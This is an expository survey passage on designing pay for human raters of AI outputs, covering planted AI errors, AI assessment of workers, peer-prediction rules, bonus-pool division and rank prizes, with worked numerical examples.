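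Suppose that checking a suggestion costs a rater $0.30 in effort and always reveals any error. If the employer pays only for correct grades, checking is worthwhile for her when the payment times p, the probability that the suggestion is wrong, is at least $0.30.

| AI suggestions that are right | Minimum payment per correct grade |
|---|---|
| 90% | $3 |
| 99% | $30 |
| 99.9% | $300 |

Most of this money would reward the rater for grades that the AI had already got right. Yin and colleagues credit Bastani and Cachon with identifying the problem in 2025, and they prove that it affects every payment rule based only on the accuracy of the rater's answers. For raters who do not mind risk, linear payment has to grow at least in proportion to 1/p. A more complicated rule may need less, but still at least in proportion to log(1/p). Both minimums grow without limit as the AI improves. If its error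 rate fell from 1% to 0.01%, the first would rise a hundredfold and the second would double.

Golden questions do not prevent this incentive collapse if the AI's suggestions on them are also nearly always right, since a rater can pass by accepting every suggestion. Liu and colleagues' method for choosing golden questions would worsen this problem because it picks the items on which a model is most certain.

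### Planting AI errors

The remedy that Yin and colleagues propose is to plant wrong suggestions whose correct answers the employer knows:

1. The employer chooses a small share ρ of the items at random.
2. On those items, the AI's suggestion is wrong. Raters know that some suggestions are planted, but not which ones.
3. A rater who corrects a planted error earns a bonus b.

The rater's gain from checking now depends on how often the employer plants errors rather than on how often the AI makes them. If checking a suggestion costs the rater $0.30 and 5% of suggestions are planted errors, a $6 bonus for each one caught covers the cost, since 5% of $6 is $0.30. The employer pays an average of $0.30 per suggestion for checking, whether the AI is right 90% or 99.9% of the time.

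The employer can plant errors by altering correct suggestions, for instance by moving a box in an image or changing a phrase. This is easy to do on a large scale, but raters may notice if the changes do not resemble the AI's usual mistakes. The employer can also reuse past AI errors that people have already corrected, which are realistic but limited in supply. Yin and colleagues suggest mixing the two. An employer who cannot change the AI's suggestions could add items on which the AI is known to fail, but the batch would then no longer reflect the usual mix of work.

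Yin and colleagues argue that a rater can identify a well-made planted error only by checking the suggestion, as the employer wants. But she might be able to use another chatbot to spot the altered suggestion and collect the bonus without reading the item. Tests that use past errors most chatbots also make would be harder to pass this way.

Planted errors also use up part of a fixed task budget, because the employer already knows the answers to those items. The ideal share of planted errors can be large. Yin and colleagues give a formula for a simple case in which full effort costs the rater $0.50 and creating planted errors costs almost nothing. If the employer pays $1 per item and a $3 bonus for each planted error corrected, the ideal share is 24%, and the rater corrects 72% of the AI's errors. A larger bonus would allow the employer to plant fewer errors.

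The evidence for the method comes from simulations. Yin and colleagues used data from an American post-election survey and a study of proteins, and combined planted errors with a rule for choosing which items people should label. For the same precision, their method cost about 80% less than the alternatives on the survey data and about 70% less on the protein data. But the simulated raters responded to pay exactly as Yin and colleagues assumed. Real raters might start to distrust correct suggestions, or learn to look only for the kinds of error the employer plants.

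### Telling workers that an AI will assess them

An employer may also want an AI model to check what raters write, such as the explanations for their grades, because this can cost much less than using people. In an experiment reported in *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026), ChatGPT assessed all the participants' writing for $11.67. Three graduate students did the same job in an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total.

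The experiment tested whether people work differently when they know an AI will judge them. In November 2024, Almog and colleagues recruited 208 people on Prolific to write captions for 20 pictures of everyday scenes. They told about half the participants that ChatGPT would assess the captions, and the rest that a graduate student would. Everyone received $8, plus $1 for each caption ranked in the top 30% for its picture. The assessors looked for captions that were interesting and accurate and that showed effort.

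| Average per caption | Human assessor expected | ChatGPT expected |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Time spent | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Score from ChatGPT, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Score from graduate students, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who expected ChatGPT to assess them wrote more in less time. ChatGPT gave their captions lower scores, but the graduate students gave them slightly higher ones. Both tended to give longer captions higher scores. When Almog and colleagues compared captions of similar length, both scored those written for ChatGPT lower, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary.

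For the graduate students, an extra 100 characters went with about one extra point. At that rate, the 22 additional characters would have raised their scores by about 0.22 points, but the scores rose by only 0.10. An employer who cares about the finished caption might reasonably accept that result, though one who has to read thousands of explanations would have less reason to welcome the extra length.

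Pasted text suggests that people were using outside help, possibly including chatbots. This does not explain the whole effect, because even among captions without pasted text, ChatGPT gave lower scores to those whose writers had expected ChatGPT to assess them. A survey afterwards suggests another reason. Participants with a human assessor rated how happy a high score would make them at 4.41 out of 5, compared with 4.09 for those with ChatGPT.

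Unlike people writing captions, raters who only choose between two chatbot answers cannot impress an assessor with length. The results apply more directly to written explanations, where an AI check might encourage raters to write and paste more text. An employer could have people read a random share of the explanations and tell raters so in advance. Having graduate students read only 5% of the work in this experiment would have cut the bill from $6,480 to about $324. Almog and colleagues did not test this mix of AI and human checks, so it is unclear whether a small chance of a human reader would change how people write.

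## Paying raters by comparing them with each other

An employer who has no golden questions and cannot afford expert re-grading can use peer prediction, which pays each rater according to how her grades compare with other raters' grades. At least two raters have to grade the same item, so a fixed task budget covers fewer items. Employers who already collect several grades per item for a majority vote need no extra grading.

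### Paying for agreement

The simplest rule pays a rater whenever her grade matches that of a randomly chosen rater of the same item. Suppose 80% of the outputs in a batch are acceptable and careful raters grade any output correctly 90% of the time. Two careful raters then agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Two raters who call everything "acceptable" without reading it agree 100% of the time, so they earn more.

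A single rater cannot profit this way if the others are careful. Careful raters call 74% of the outputs acceptable, so a rater who always says "acceptable" matches them 74% of the time, compared with 82% if she reads the outputs. If the pay for the extra eight points covers her effort, careful grading is an equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by changing her behaviour alone. Saying "acceptable" to everything is another equilibrium, and it pays better. Because reading adds only eight points, each match would have to pay about $21 to cover care that takes $1.67 worth of time per item, as in the skimming example.

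Less accurate raters may have a reason to misreport even when everyone else is honest. Suppose careful raters are right only 75% of the time. When one of them finds an output unacceptable, a second careful rater has only a 46% chance of agreeing, because most outputs are acceptable and the first rater's verdict may be a mistake. She is therefore more likely to be paid if she says "acceptable". Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* that paying for agreement typically encourages honesty only if each rater believes her own verdict is the one her peers are most likely to share.

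In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published a rule that avoids this second problem and gave peer prediction its name. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, describe how it works:

1. The rater reports her grade.
2. The employer calculates how likely a second rater is to say "acceptable", given that report.
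3. The employer compares this probability with the second rater's actual grade, using a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, people maximise their expected score by stating what they really believe.

With 90% accuracy, a report of "acceptable" counts as a prediction that another rater will say "acceptable" with 88% probability, and a report of "unacceptable" counts as a prediction of 35%. A careful rater would give these same probabilities after reading the output, so honesty pays best if the others are honest. But the lazy equilibrium, in which every rater says "acceptable", remains. Under the Brier rule, a common proper scoring rule, lazy raters average 0.97 points, while careful and honest raters average 0.72.

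Kong and colleagues show that for yes-or-no grades, an employer can adjust the payment rule so that honest grading pays raters more than any other equilibrium. To do so, the employer must know in advance how often raters give each grade and how their grades relate. An employer starting a new kind of grading job probably doesn't know this.

### Subtracting the agreement that needs no reading

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, avoid the need for such knowledge by using several items at once. Their rule in its simplest form works as follows:

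1. Two raters, Mia and Noah, both grade item 1.
2. Mia also grades item 2, which Noah does not see, and Noah grades item 3, which Mia does not see.
3. Mia gains a point if her grade for item 1 matches Noah's.
4. She loses a point if her grade for item 2 matches Noah's grade for item 3.

Items 2 and 3 are different outputs, so a match between those grades reflects only how often each rater says "acceptable". On average,

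score = agreement on the same item − agreement across different items

Careful raters in the example agree on the same item 82% of the time. Each says "acceptable" 74% of the time, so they agree across different items 0.74² + 0.26² = 61.5% of the time. Their average score is the difference, 0.82 − 0.615 = 0.205. Raters who always say "acceptable" agree 100% of the time both on the same item and across different items, so they score zero. Raters who pick grades at random also score zero on average, however often they pick "acceptable".

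Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest grading is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. The result holds even if raters differ in ability and the employer doesn't know how accurate they are. The proof assumes that raters cannot find out whom the employer will compare them with.

Raters would also earn 0.205 if they all read carefully and then reported the opposite of what they thought. Zheng, Yu and Chen point out in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) that many rules of this family share this weakness, because raters can always swap the labels. The weakness is probably harmless in practice, since swapping saves no effort.

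The size of the reward is a bigger problem. If careful raters are right with probability q and a share a of the outputs is acceptable, then

average score = 2(2q − 1)² × a(1 − a)

The table assumes 90% accuracy and care that costs the rater $1.67 per item.

| Outputs that are acceptable | Average score for careful grading | Payment per point needed to cover the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.320 | $5 |
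| 80% | 0.205 | $8 |
| 95% | 0.061 | $27 |
| 99% | 0.013 | $132 |

In every row, a careful rater earns an average of $1.67 per item, but in the last row that average comes from wins and losses of $132 that almost cancel out. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding a point to every score so that nobody owes money, but that would cost the employer another $132 per item. The rule therefore suits batches in which neither answer is much more common than the other. Comparisons between two outputs meet this condition if the employer shows the outputs in random order, because the better one is then equally likely to be on the left or the right.

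*Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum* (Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca, 2016) extends the original rule from two possible answers to any number. A rater whose grade makes up a share R of all grades in the batch scores 1/R − 1 if she matches her peer and −1 if she doesn't. In the 80% batch, a match on "acceptable" earns 1/0.74 − 1 = 0.35 points, and a match on "unacceptable" earns 1/0.26 − 1 = 2.85. The larger reward for the rarer verdict offsets the temptation to give the common one. A rater who doesn't read scores zero on average, whichever answer she gives.

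### Cues that everyone can see

These rules subtract the agreement that comes from each rater's habits, but not the agreement that comes from a visible feature of the item. Suppose half the outputs are long, and every rater calls the long ones acceptable and the short ones unacceptable. The raters always agree on the same item and agree half the time across different items, so they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. That is more than twice what careful raters earn, and they can do it without reading the outputs. The Peer Truth Serum has the same flaw, since it gives 1 point to raters who go by length and about 0.53 to careful raters.

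The rules depend on items looking alike until somebody reads them. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) formally assumes that tasks are "a priori similar". A batch that mixes subjects can violate this assumption. If answers about code usually fail and answers about cooking usually pass, raters can grade by subject alone and still earn a positive score.

Raters don't have to conspire for this to happen. Suppose length has nothing to do with quality, and the employer pays $16.30 per point, twice the minimum for the 80% batch. If everyone else is careful, a careful rater earns $3.34 per item for $1.67 worth of effort, while one who goes by length averages nothing. If a share s of the others go by length, the two earn

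careful: (1 − s) × $3.34 − $1.67

by length: s × $8.15

Once s passes about 15%, going by length pays better, and each rater who switches makes it more attractive for the rest.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this problem affects every payment rule that works without advance knowledge of how raters' judgements are distributed. For any such rule, there are situations in which all the raters would earn more by following a superficial cue than by grading carefully. Their example is students who grade one another's essays and can see length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance.

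The proof relies on the employer seeing only the reports. Reports based on a cue can have exactly the same statistical pattern as careful reports, and the rule must then pay the same for both. Since the cue takes no effort to observe, raters are better off using it.

The theorem shows only that such situations exist. For example, a cue that marks just 2% of the outputs would earn raters 1 − (0.98² + 0.02²), or about 0.04, which is much less than the reward for care. Cues are dangerous when they split the batch fairly evenly, as length often does.

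An employer who knows the cue can cancel it out. If the employer compares grades across different items only when both are long or both are short, raters who go by length always agree across items too, and their score falls to 1 − 1 = 0. Careful raters still earn 0.205 if length is unrelated to quality. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea against workers who copy a chatbot. The employer obtains labels from AI models and measures how much more workers agree than those labels would predict. Zhang and colleagues report that this method reliably detected low-effort cheating in real crowdsourcing data.

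This correction also lowers the score of honest raters. Suppose the chatbot is as accurate as careful raters and makes its mistakes independently of theirs. In the 80% batch, comparing only items to which the chatbot gave the same label would reduce the score for careful grading from 0.205 to about 0.096, because the chatbot's label already predicts much of what a careful rater would say. The employer would have to pay more than twice as much per point, and raters might still be using a different chatbot.

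### Adding peer comparison to true checks

Dasgupta and Ghosh considered random checks against the truth too wasteful on the scale needed to motivate raters, but they did not set out the calculation. Gao and colleagues did. They compared two designs that both check a random share of items against a trusted grader. One pays a flat amount for unchecked items, and the other pays for them by peer prediction. Gao and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the peer-prediction design needs at least as many checks as the flat-pay design, even though it seems to use more information. This holds for every applicable peer-prediction rule that they knew of.

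An invented example shows why. Suppose the trusted grader is always right, and the employer scores checked items with Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, using the trusted grader as the peer. In the 80% batch, a careful rater averages 0.256 points on checked items, and a rater who judges by length averages zero. Each point is worth $65, and care costs $1.67 per item.

| Payment for unchecked items | What the employer wants to guarantee | Items to check |
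|---|---|---|
| Flat | Care pays best for each rater, whatever the others do | 10% |
| Peer prediction | All raters earn more by being careful than by all going by length | 58% |
| Peer prediction | One careful rater earns more than the others if they all go by length | 70% |

Flat pay gives the rater the same amount for an unchecked item whatever she does, so the checks only have to cover her effort. Under peer prediction, the checks must also outweigh the $32.50 that raters earn on each unchecked item when they all go by length. Paying only $8.15 per point for the peer comparison would lower the last two figures to about 21% and 28%, still more than flat pay requires. Gao and colleagues report that they used the flat-pay design in a large university class for three years and that it worked well.

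The proof assumes that raters don't mind risk and follow the same strategy on every item. It also assumes that the trusted grades are unbiased and that a rater who knows she will be checked is better off taking care. In the main analysis, observing the cue takes no effort and every rater sees it identically. The designer minimises the number of checks and ignores the cost of the rewards, which is reasonable for course marks but not for wages. Counting wages would not help peer prediction in the example, because with flat pay and 10% checks, the part of a careful rater's pay that depends on her score averages only $1.67 per item.

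A defender of peer prediction can reply that the theorem requires protection against the worst equilibrium. Suppose the employer can afford to check only 5% of items. With flat pay, careful grading then earns the rater an extra $0.83 per item, which is less than it costs her, so she skims. With peer prediction, careful grading is at least a possible equilibrium. An employer who thinks raters are unlikely to settle on a shared cue might reasonably prefer peer prediction despite the risk.

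Including a few trusted raters could also encourage careful grading. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if each item has even a small chance of getting a reliable rater, careful grading becomes essentially the only equilibrium under their rule. But their model has no cues, such as length, that raters could follow instead. Always saying "acceptable" scores zero, so even a small chance of matching a reliable rater can make care worthwhile if each point pays enough. Grading by length scores 0.5 whenever the peer does the same, and a small chance of meeting a reliable rater cannot outweigh that.

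In 2015, De Alfaro, Polychronopoulos and Shavlovsky proposed a different arrangement, which Gao and colleagues summarise. The employer places raters in layers, checks the top layer against trusted grades, and scores each lower layer against the one above it. The checks give the top layer a reason to be careful, which gives the second layer a reason to be careful, and so on down. If the employer checks five raters and each rater serves as the reference for ten others, three layers cover 555 people. A rater who grades by length gains nothing when others in her layer do the same. However, the arrangement works only if raters know which layer they are in and trust that the layer above is careful.

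The employer could also choose which outputs to check after seeing the grades. Gao and colleagues suggest this to catch empty agreement with fewer checks, but they do not develop the idea. In the length example, the employer could focus on long outputs that every rater passed and short ones that every rater failed.

### What people do under these rules

Experiments have given mixed results. The most discouraging is *Trick or Treat* (2014), in which Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams had Mechanical Turk workers play a simple peer-prediction game. Each player received a private signal and reported it, truthfully or not. Some earned peer-prediction payments and others a flat reward. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey of the field, the players on peer-prediction payments saw what each combination of reports would pay and quickly began to coordinate on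 false reports that paid more. Those on flat pay told the truth more often, though they had no financial reason to.

Kong and colleagues raise two reservations. Reporting the signal took hardly any effort, so the experiment did not test whether the payments would make people work harder. The players also saw the payoffs without being told that honesty was an equilibrium, which a real employer would have good reason to explain. Rating model outputs takes more effort, so raters might need the payments more than these players did, but they would also save much more effort by coordinating.

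Tasks that involve real work have given better results. Peer-based pay did best in the experiment by Shaw, Horton and Chen, where workers classified a website's content. Radanovic and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Huang and Fu in which people counted the nouns in a list of 30 English words. A bonus for matching one randomly chosen peer improved accuracy more than a bonus for matching a known answer. A list of words offers few obvious cues to the number of nouns, so counting may have been the easiest way to match a peer.

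Radanovic and colleagues ran their own test in an artificial intelligence course at EPFL, a university in Lausanne. Students graded one another's quiz answers for bonus points, with the correct solutions in front of them, and the researchers compared their grades with those of teaching assistants. Each of three groups worked under a different scheme in each of three quizzes. The first two quizzes, in which each student graded four partial solutions, showed no significant differences. In the third, each student graded ten.

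| Basis for bonus points in the third quiz | Students | Wrong grades |
|---|---|---|
| Peer Truth Serum | 16 | 6.9% |
| Plain agreement with a peer | 16 | 10.5% |
| Taking part | 14 | 12.0% |

The Peer Truth Serum did significantly better than both plain agreement and flat points, though its advantage over flat points only just met the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.0497). Plain agreement was not significantly better than flat points. The evidence is modest, with 46 students and a positive result in one quiz out of three. The conditions were also favourable, because students who have the solutions can judge well if they try. Before grading, those under the Peer Truth Serum answered a practice question about what a correct grade would earn if everybody else graded correctly. This directed them towards the honest equilibrium, which nobody had pointed out to the players in *Trick or Treat*.

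None of these experiments used raters who grade chatbot answers for a living. Contractors on a long project have more time than students to notice which cues raise their pay, and they may be able to discuss those cues online.

### Effort and honesty in preference grades

A payment rule can make it worthwhile for raters to report honestly but not to put in the effort of reading. If Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays $5 per point in the 80% batch, a rater who has already read an output does best to report what she thinks. But careful grading earns her only about $1.02 per item, less than the $1.67 that reading costs her, so she won't read the output.

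*Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, 2025) models RLHF grading with raters who choose both how much effort to make and whether to report truthfully. The model makes the same assumptions about preferences as reward model training. The paper defines three properties that a good payment rule should have. As the names suggest, Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility is meant to stop raters from settling on grades they give without judging the outputs, ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility concerns truthful reporting, and Effort Competitiveness concerns the reward for effort. The paper also proposes a rule, Acyclic Peer Agreement, but this is still a research plan, since Manyika and colleagues only "hope to prove" in the abstract that the rule has all three properties.

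Peer prediction is harder to use for preference grades than for factual ones because careful raters disagree. Suppose the employer shows pairs of outputs in random order and careful raters split 80–20 on each pair. Two of them agree 68% of the time on the same pair and 50% of the time across different pairs, so the score is the difference, 0.18. If they split 60–40, the score is only 0.02, and the employer would have to pay about $84 per point to cover $1.67 worth of effort.

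A rater who knows that her taste is unusual also has a reason to hide it. Suppose 80% of raters always prefer one kind of answer and 20% always prefer the other. An honest rater in the minority matches a random peer on 20% of the pairs and scores 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. If she reports what the majority prefers, she scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If everyone in the minority did this, the grades would no longer show the disagreement that a developer might want to measure.

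*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to an older rule that might help, Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004). Each rater gives her own answer and predicts how others will answer, and the rule rewards answers that turn out more common than predicted. If raters predict on average that 15% will prefer the brief answer and 20% do, that answer earns a reward even though most raters disagree with it. But making predictions takes extra time on every item, and Dasgupta and Ghosh note that the rule's guarantees require a very large number of raters per item, so an employer with three or four could not rely on them.

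### Ranking several outputs

Chen and colleagues show that paying for plain agreement can be enough if raters rank several outputs instead of approving or rejecting each one. The employer pays a rater for each pair of outputs that she and a randomly chosen peer put in the same order. Four outputs form six pairs. If one rater ranks them A, B, C, D and her peer ranks them B, A, C, D, they agree on five of the six.

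The rule avoids the "acceptable" problem because, before anyone reads the outputs, A is as likely to be better than B as the reverse. A rater who finds A better therefore has reason to think her peer will too. Chen and colleagues assume that the outputs have a true order and that each rater makes some errors but is more likely than not to order any pair correctly. Some raters can be more accurate than others, but the assumption does not fit a group whose tastes differ.

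Under these conditions, if the other raters are honest, an honest rater is at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any given score. Honesty therefore also suits a rater who dislikes risk, which a higher average score alone would not guarantee.

The lazy equilibria return if raters can all use the same outside ordering. For example, if everyone ranks the outputs from longest to shortest, they agree on every pair and earn the maximum. For their strongest result, Chen and colleagues assume that raters cannot do this. The employer can keep raters from using screen position by shuffling the outputs separately for each of them, but they can still use length. Chen and colleagues tested the rule on simulated rankings and on a dataset of people's sushi preferences. They list ranking chatbot responses as a possible use but have not tried the rule on paid raters.

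Chen and colleagues describe an earlier rule, from 2024, that needs less overlap between raters. Each rater compares one pair of outputs, and the employer scores her answer against two other raters' comparisons of related pairs. The rule suits large jobs in which few raters see the same two outputs.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to the models themselves. Several models answer the same question, and each answer earns points if reading it helps another model, acting as an expert, to predict the other answers:

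points = ln(probability of the other answer after reading this one) − ln(probability before)

If the expert model's estimate rises from 20% to 40%, the answer earns ln 2, or about 0.69 points. Developers can use the points to evaluate models or reward them in training, without an answer key. If models share a misconception, one model's answer might also help the expert predict another's, much as one rater's grade helps predict another's when both grade by length.

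Many of the honesty results for these scores hold when pay rises in proportion to the score, but *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) warns that they can fail when all the money goes to the highest scorer. A rater may then misreport to make her score more variable, accepting a lower average score for a better chance of coming first.

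## Dividing a fixed bonus pool among raters

Golden questions, expert re-grading and peer comparison all give an employer a score for each rater. When the bonus pool is fixed, the employer also needs a rule for turning those scores into shares of the pool. The table shows how five rules would divide $1,000 among five raters with invented scores. The zero-sum adjustment first assigns each rater $200, then moves money from raters who scored below the others' average to those who scored above it.

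| Rater's score | Proportional shares | Zero-sum adjustment | Winner takes all | Top two split the pool | Everyone above 70% splits the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $237 | $235 | $1,000 | $500 | $250 |
| 86% | $226 | $225 | $0 | $500 | $250 |
| 80% | $211 | $210 | $0 | $0 | $250 |
| 74% | $195 | $195 | $0 | $0 | $250 |
| 50% | $132 | $135 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Proportional shares and the zero-sum adjustment pay almost the same amounts here, but of the two, only proportional shares can reward a rater for misreporting her beliefs. Under the other three rules, a small difference in score can change a rater's bonus much more. That can draw more effort from raters, but it leaves some of them with no bonus.

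### Why proportional shares reward false reports

Suppose raters state how likely an output is to pass a later check, and the employer scores each report with

score = 1 − (outcome − report)²

The outcome is 1 if the output passes and 0 if it fails. This is a proper scoring rule. A rater who thinks the output has an 80% chance of passing expects 0.84 points for reporting 80% and 0.83 for reporting 70%.

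Now suppose she and a rival divide a pool in proportion to their scores, and the rival reports 90%.

| Her report | Her share if the output passes | Her share if it fails | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 49.2% | 65.5% | 52.5% |
| 70% | 47.9% | 72.9% | 52.9% |

She now earns more by reporting 70%. If both raters report what they believe, their scores add up to 1.95 when the output passes and 0.55 when it fails. The pool is the same size in both cases, so each point is worth more when the output fails. She therefore gains by moving her report towards failure, where both raters score badly. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) warn that dividing by the total score biases reports towards less likely outcomes in this way.

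A gain of 0.4 percentage points is small, but the incentive to misreport grows with the size of the group. If everyone in a large group believes the probability is 80% and the others report it truthfully, a single rater does best by reporting 60%, which earns her about 5.6% more than an equal share. If they all reason this way, they end up reporting about 70%. The employer cannot correct this by collecting more reports, because the average will still be about 70%.

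The distortion nearly disappears when the pool depends on many independent checks, because the total score then varies little. With 100 checks, the best report in the same large group is about 79.9%. Proportional sharing therefore distorts reports most when the employer checks only a few items, or when the checked outputs tend to pass or fail together, for example because one model wrote them all.

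### Subtracting the other raters' scores

The zero-sum adjustment removes the distortion even with a single check. If n raters share a pool of B dollars, each receives

payment = (B/n) × (1 + own score − mean score of the others)

A rater cannot change the others' mean score, and each point of her own score always adds B/n dollars to her pay. She therefore maximises her expected pay by maximising her expected score, which under a proper scoring rule means reporting honestly. In the two-rater example with a $1,000 pool, she expects $505 for reporting 80% and $500 for reporting 70%.

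The payments add up to B because the formula adds each rater's score to that rater's own payment and subtracts it in equal parts from the other raters' payments. If scores lie between 0 and 1, nobody receives less than zero or more than twice an equal share.

Kilgour and Gerchak published the subtraction in 2004, without the equal starting shares. Their payments add up to zero, so raters who do worse than the others owe money. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) notes that zero-sum payments can discourage people from taking part. A bonus pool reduces this problem because every rater starts with B/n dollars.

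The main weakness of the adjusted rule is that it gives each rater little reason to work. A rater who reports 50% for every output without reading any of them always scores 0.75. One who reads the outputs and becomes 80% sure each time averages 0.84. If ten raters share $1,000, the extra 0.09 points are worth $9 for the whole batch. In the earlier batch of 100 comparisons, careful reading took time worth $167 per rater. The pool would have to be about $18,600 to make careful reading worthwhile, although the time it takes all ten raters is worth only $1,670. The employer could instead multiply the differences between scores by 11, but raters with bad scores might then owe money.

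The rule also assumes that raters act alone. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (2012) shows that honesty is not always best when they cooperate. Suppose ten raters share $1,000, and one believes an output has a 60% chance of passing while another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report 75%, they earn $4 more together than they would by reporting honestly, whether the output passes or fails. The average report stays the same, but the employer no longer learns that the two disagreed.

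Some related rules let raters choose how much to stake on each report. A rater's gain or loss is her stake multiplied by the difference between her score and the group's stake-weighted average score. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) cites a 2008 proof that only this family of rules meets a set of conditions including honesty and a balanced budget.

Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, point out two limits. A person who maximises her expected payment stakes nothing if she expects to score below average and as much as possible otherwise, so her stake says little about how confident she is. She may also have a reason to misreport if seeing other people's reports would change her own belief. Their alternative pays

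stake × (own score − a baseline from the others' scores − c × stake)

where c is a positive constant. Her best stake is her expected lead over the baseline divided by 2c, so it grows with the size of the lead. However, the payments no longer balance exactly, and the organiser may have to add money, up to a limit chosen in advance. Luo and colleagues tested the rule on AI models that answer questions, not on paid raters.

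### Single prizes and lotteries

Giving the whole pool to the highest scorer encourages much larger distortions than proportional sharing. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which she considers 20% likely. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she considers 80% likely.

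Some real contestants reason like this. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest for predicting college basketball results on the data science website Kaggle. He told Kaggle that he had modelled the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission with the best chance of winning a prize.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a tournament with five questions and 31 players, one of whom knew the true probabilities. That player finished in the top three 13.46% of the time when reporting them honestly, 16.2% when distorting one answer, and 17.3% when distorting two. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Sempere and Lawsen reported the best of many distortions they tried. In tournaments with more than about ten questions, distorting one answer helped much less.

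Competing for a fixed prize also discourages people from helping one another. The organisers of one forecasting tournament with a $50,000 prize had to require at least three comments from each participant. A top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with prize money. Even under the zero-sum adjustment, raters who share a bonus pool have the same reason not to explain an unclear guideline to a colleague, because they earn less when the colleague scores better.

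An organiser who wants to award a single prize can keep reports honest by using a lottery. Witkowski and colleagues, who published an earlier version in 2018, use each person's share under the zero-sum formula as her chance of winning. With ten people, everyone starts with a 10% chance, and nobody can have more than 20%. Honesty gives each person the best chance of winning, whatever her attitude to risk. They also prove that a contest without chance cannot always give people a strict reason to be honest.

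The best forecaster often loses such a lottery. To improve her chances, Witkowski and colleagues suggest holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Forecasters still have an incentive to report honestly if they believe the questions are unrelated, and the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows.

It can take many questions, though, for the rater with the highest average score to win the most lotteries. Suppose one of ten raters averages 0.84 and the other nine average 0.75. She has a 10.9% chance of winning each lottery, and each of the others has a 9.9% chance. After 100 questions, she expects to have won about 11 lotteries and each rival about 10, but chance typically shifts each total by about three. After 10,000 questions, the expected totals are 1,090 and 990, and chance typically shifts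 each by about 30, so she usually comes first.

Paying raters their shares directly would give them the same average income with much less risk. The lottery is therefore more useful for a public contest that needs a winner than for dividing wages. Sempere and Lawsen also recommend lotteries, but they warn that people have little reason to work hard if a better score raises their chances too little, and have a reason to distort their reports again if it raises them too much.

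### The cost of never charging a rater

Good incentives would cost employers less if they could take money from raters for bad work. Economists use the term "limited liability" for a rule that forbids this. In *Dwelling on the Negative* (2013), Witkowski, Bachrach and colleagues study raters who say which of two items is better and earn money when they agree with another rater. They find that ruling out negative payments raises the expected cost by a factor of 2 to 5.

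An invented example shows where the extra cost comes from. Suppose careful raters pick the better item 90% of the time, and being careful takes $1.67 worth of time per item. Two careful raters would then agree on 82% of items, while a guesser would agree with a careful rater on 50%.

| Payment rule | Careful rater's average pay | Guesser's average pay |
|---|---|---|
| $5.22 for a match, nothing for a mismatch | $4.28 | $2.61 |
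| $2.61 for a match, minus $2.61 for a mismatch | $1.67 | $0 |

Raters earn an extra $1.67 for being careful under both rules, but the first rule costs about 2.6 times as much because it also pays for lucky matches. Another advantage of the second rule is that less able raters choose to stay away, which the 2013 paper proves for a similar scheme. Someone who is right only 80% of the time would match a careful rater on 74% of items and earn $1.25 for $1.67 worth of effort.

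Employers can get most of this saving without charging raters if they add up gains and losses over a long batch and pay nothing when the total is negative. Over 100 items, a careful rater would average $167 and almost never end up below zero. A guesser would average about $10, because she would keep any positive total and lose nothing on a negative one. The employer could outweigh that $10 by paying slightly more per match. Raters would need to see how the employer calculated the total.

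### Rank prizes and effort

An employer can also avoid negative pay by awarding prizes according to rank. *High-Effort Crowds* (Zhang and Schoenebeck, 2023) argues that this usually costs much less than linear pay. In one of its examples, full effort costs a rater $10 and earns her an average score of 10, while 90% effort costs her $9 and earns 9.9. The last $1 of effort adds only 0.1 points, so linear pay has to offer $10 per point to make it worthwhile, or $100 for full effort. Deducting $90 from everyone would bring her average pay down to $10, but a rater who scored zero would owe $90.

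Suppose instead that two such raters compete for a single prize of $22, so the employer pays $22 rather than $200. Luck typically moves each score by 0.1 in either direction. If both make full effort, each has a 50% chance of winning and expected winnings of $11. If one drops to 90% effort, she saves $1, but her chance of winning falls to 24% and her expected winnings fall to $5.28.

The prize works so well because luck is small enough for a slight drop in effort to have a large effect on rank. Zhang and Schoenebeck call this property of a score its sensitivity:

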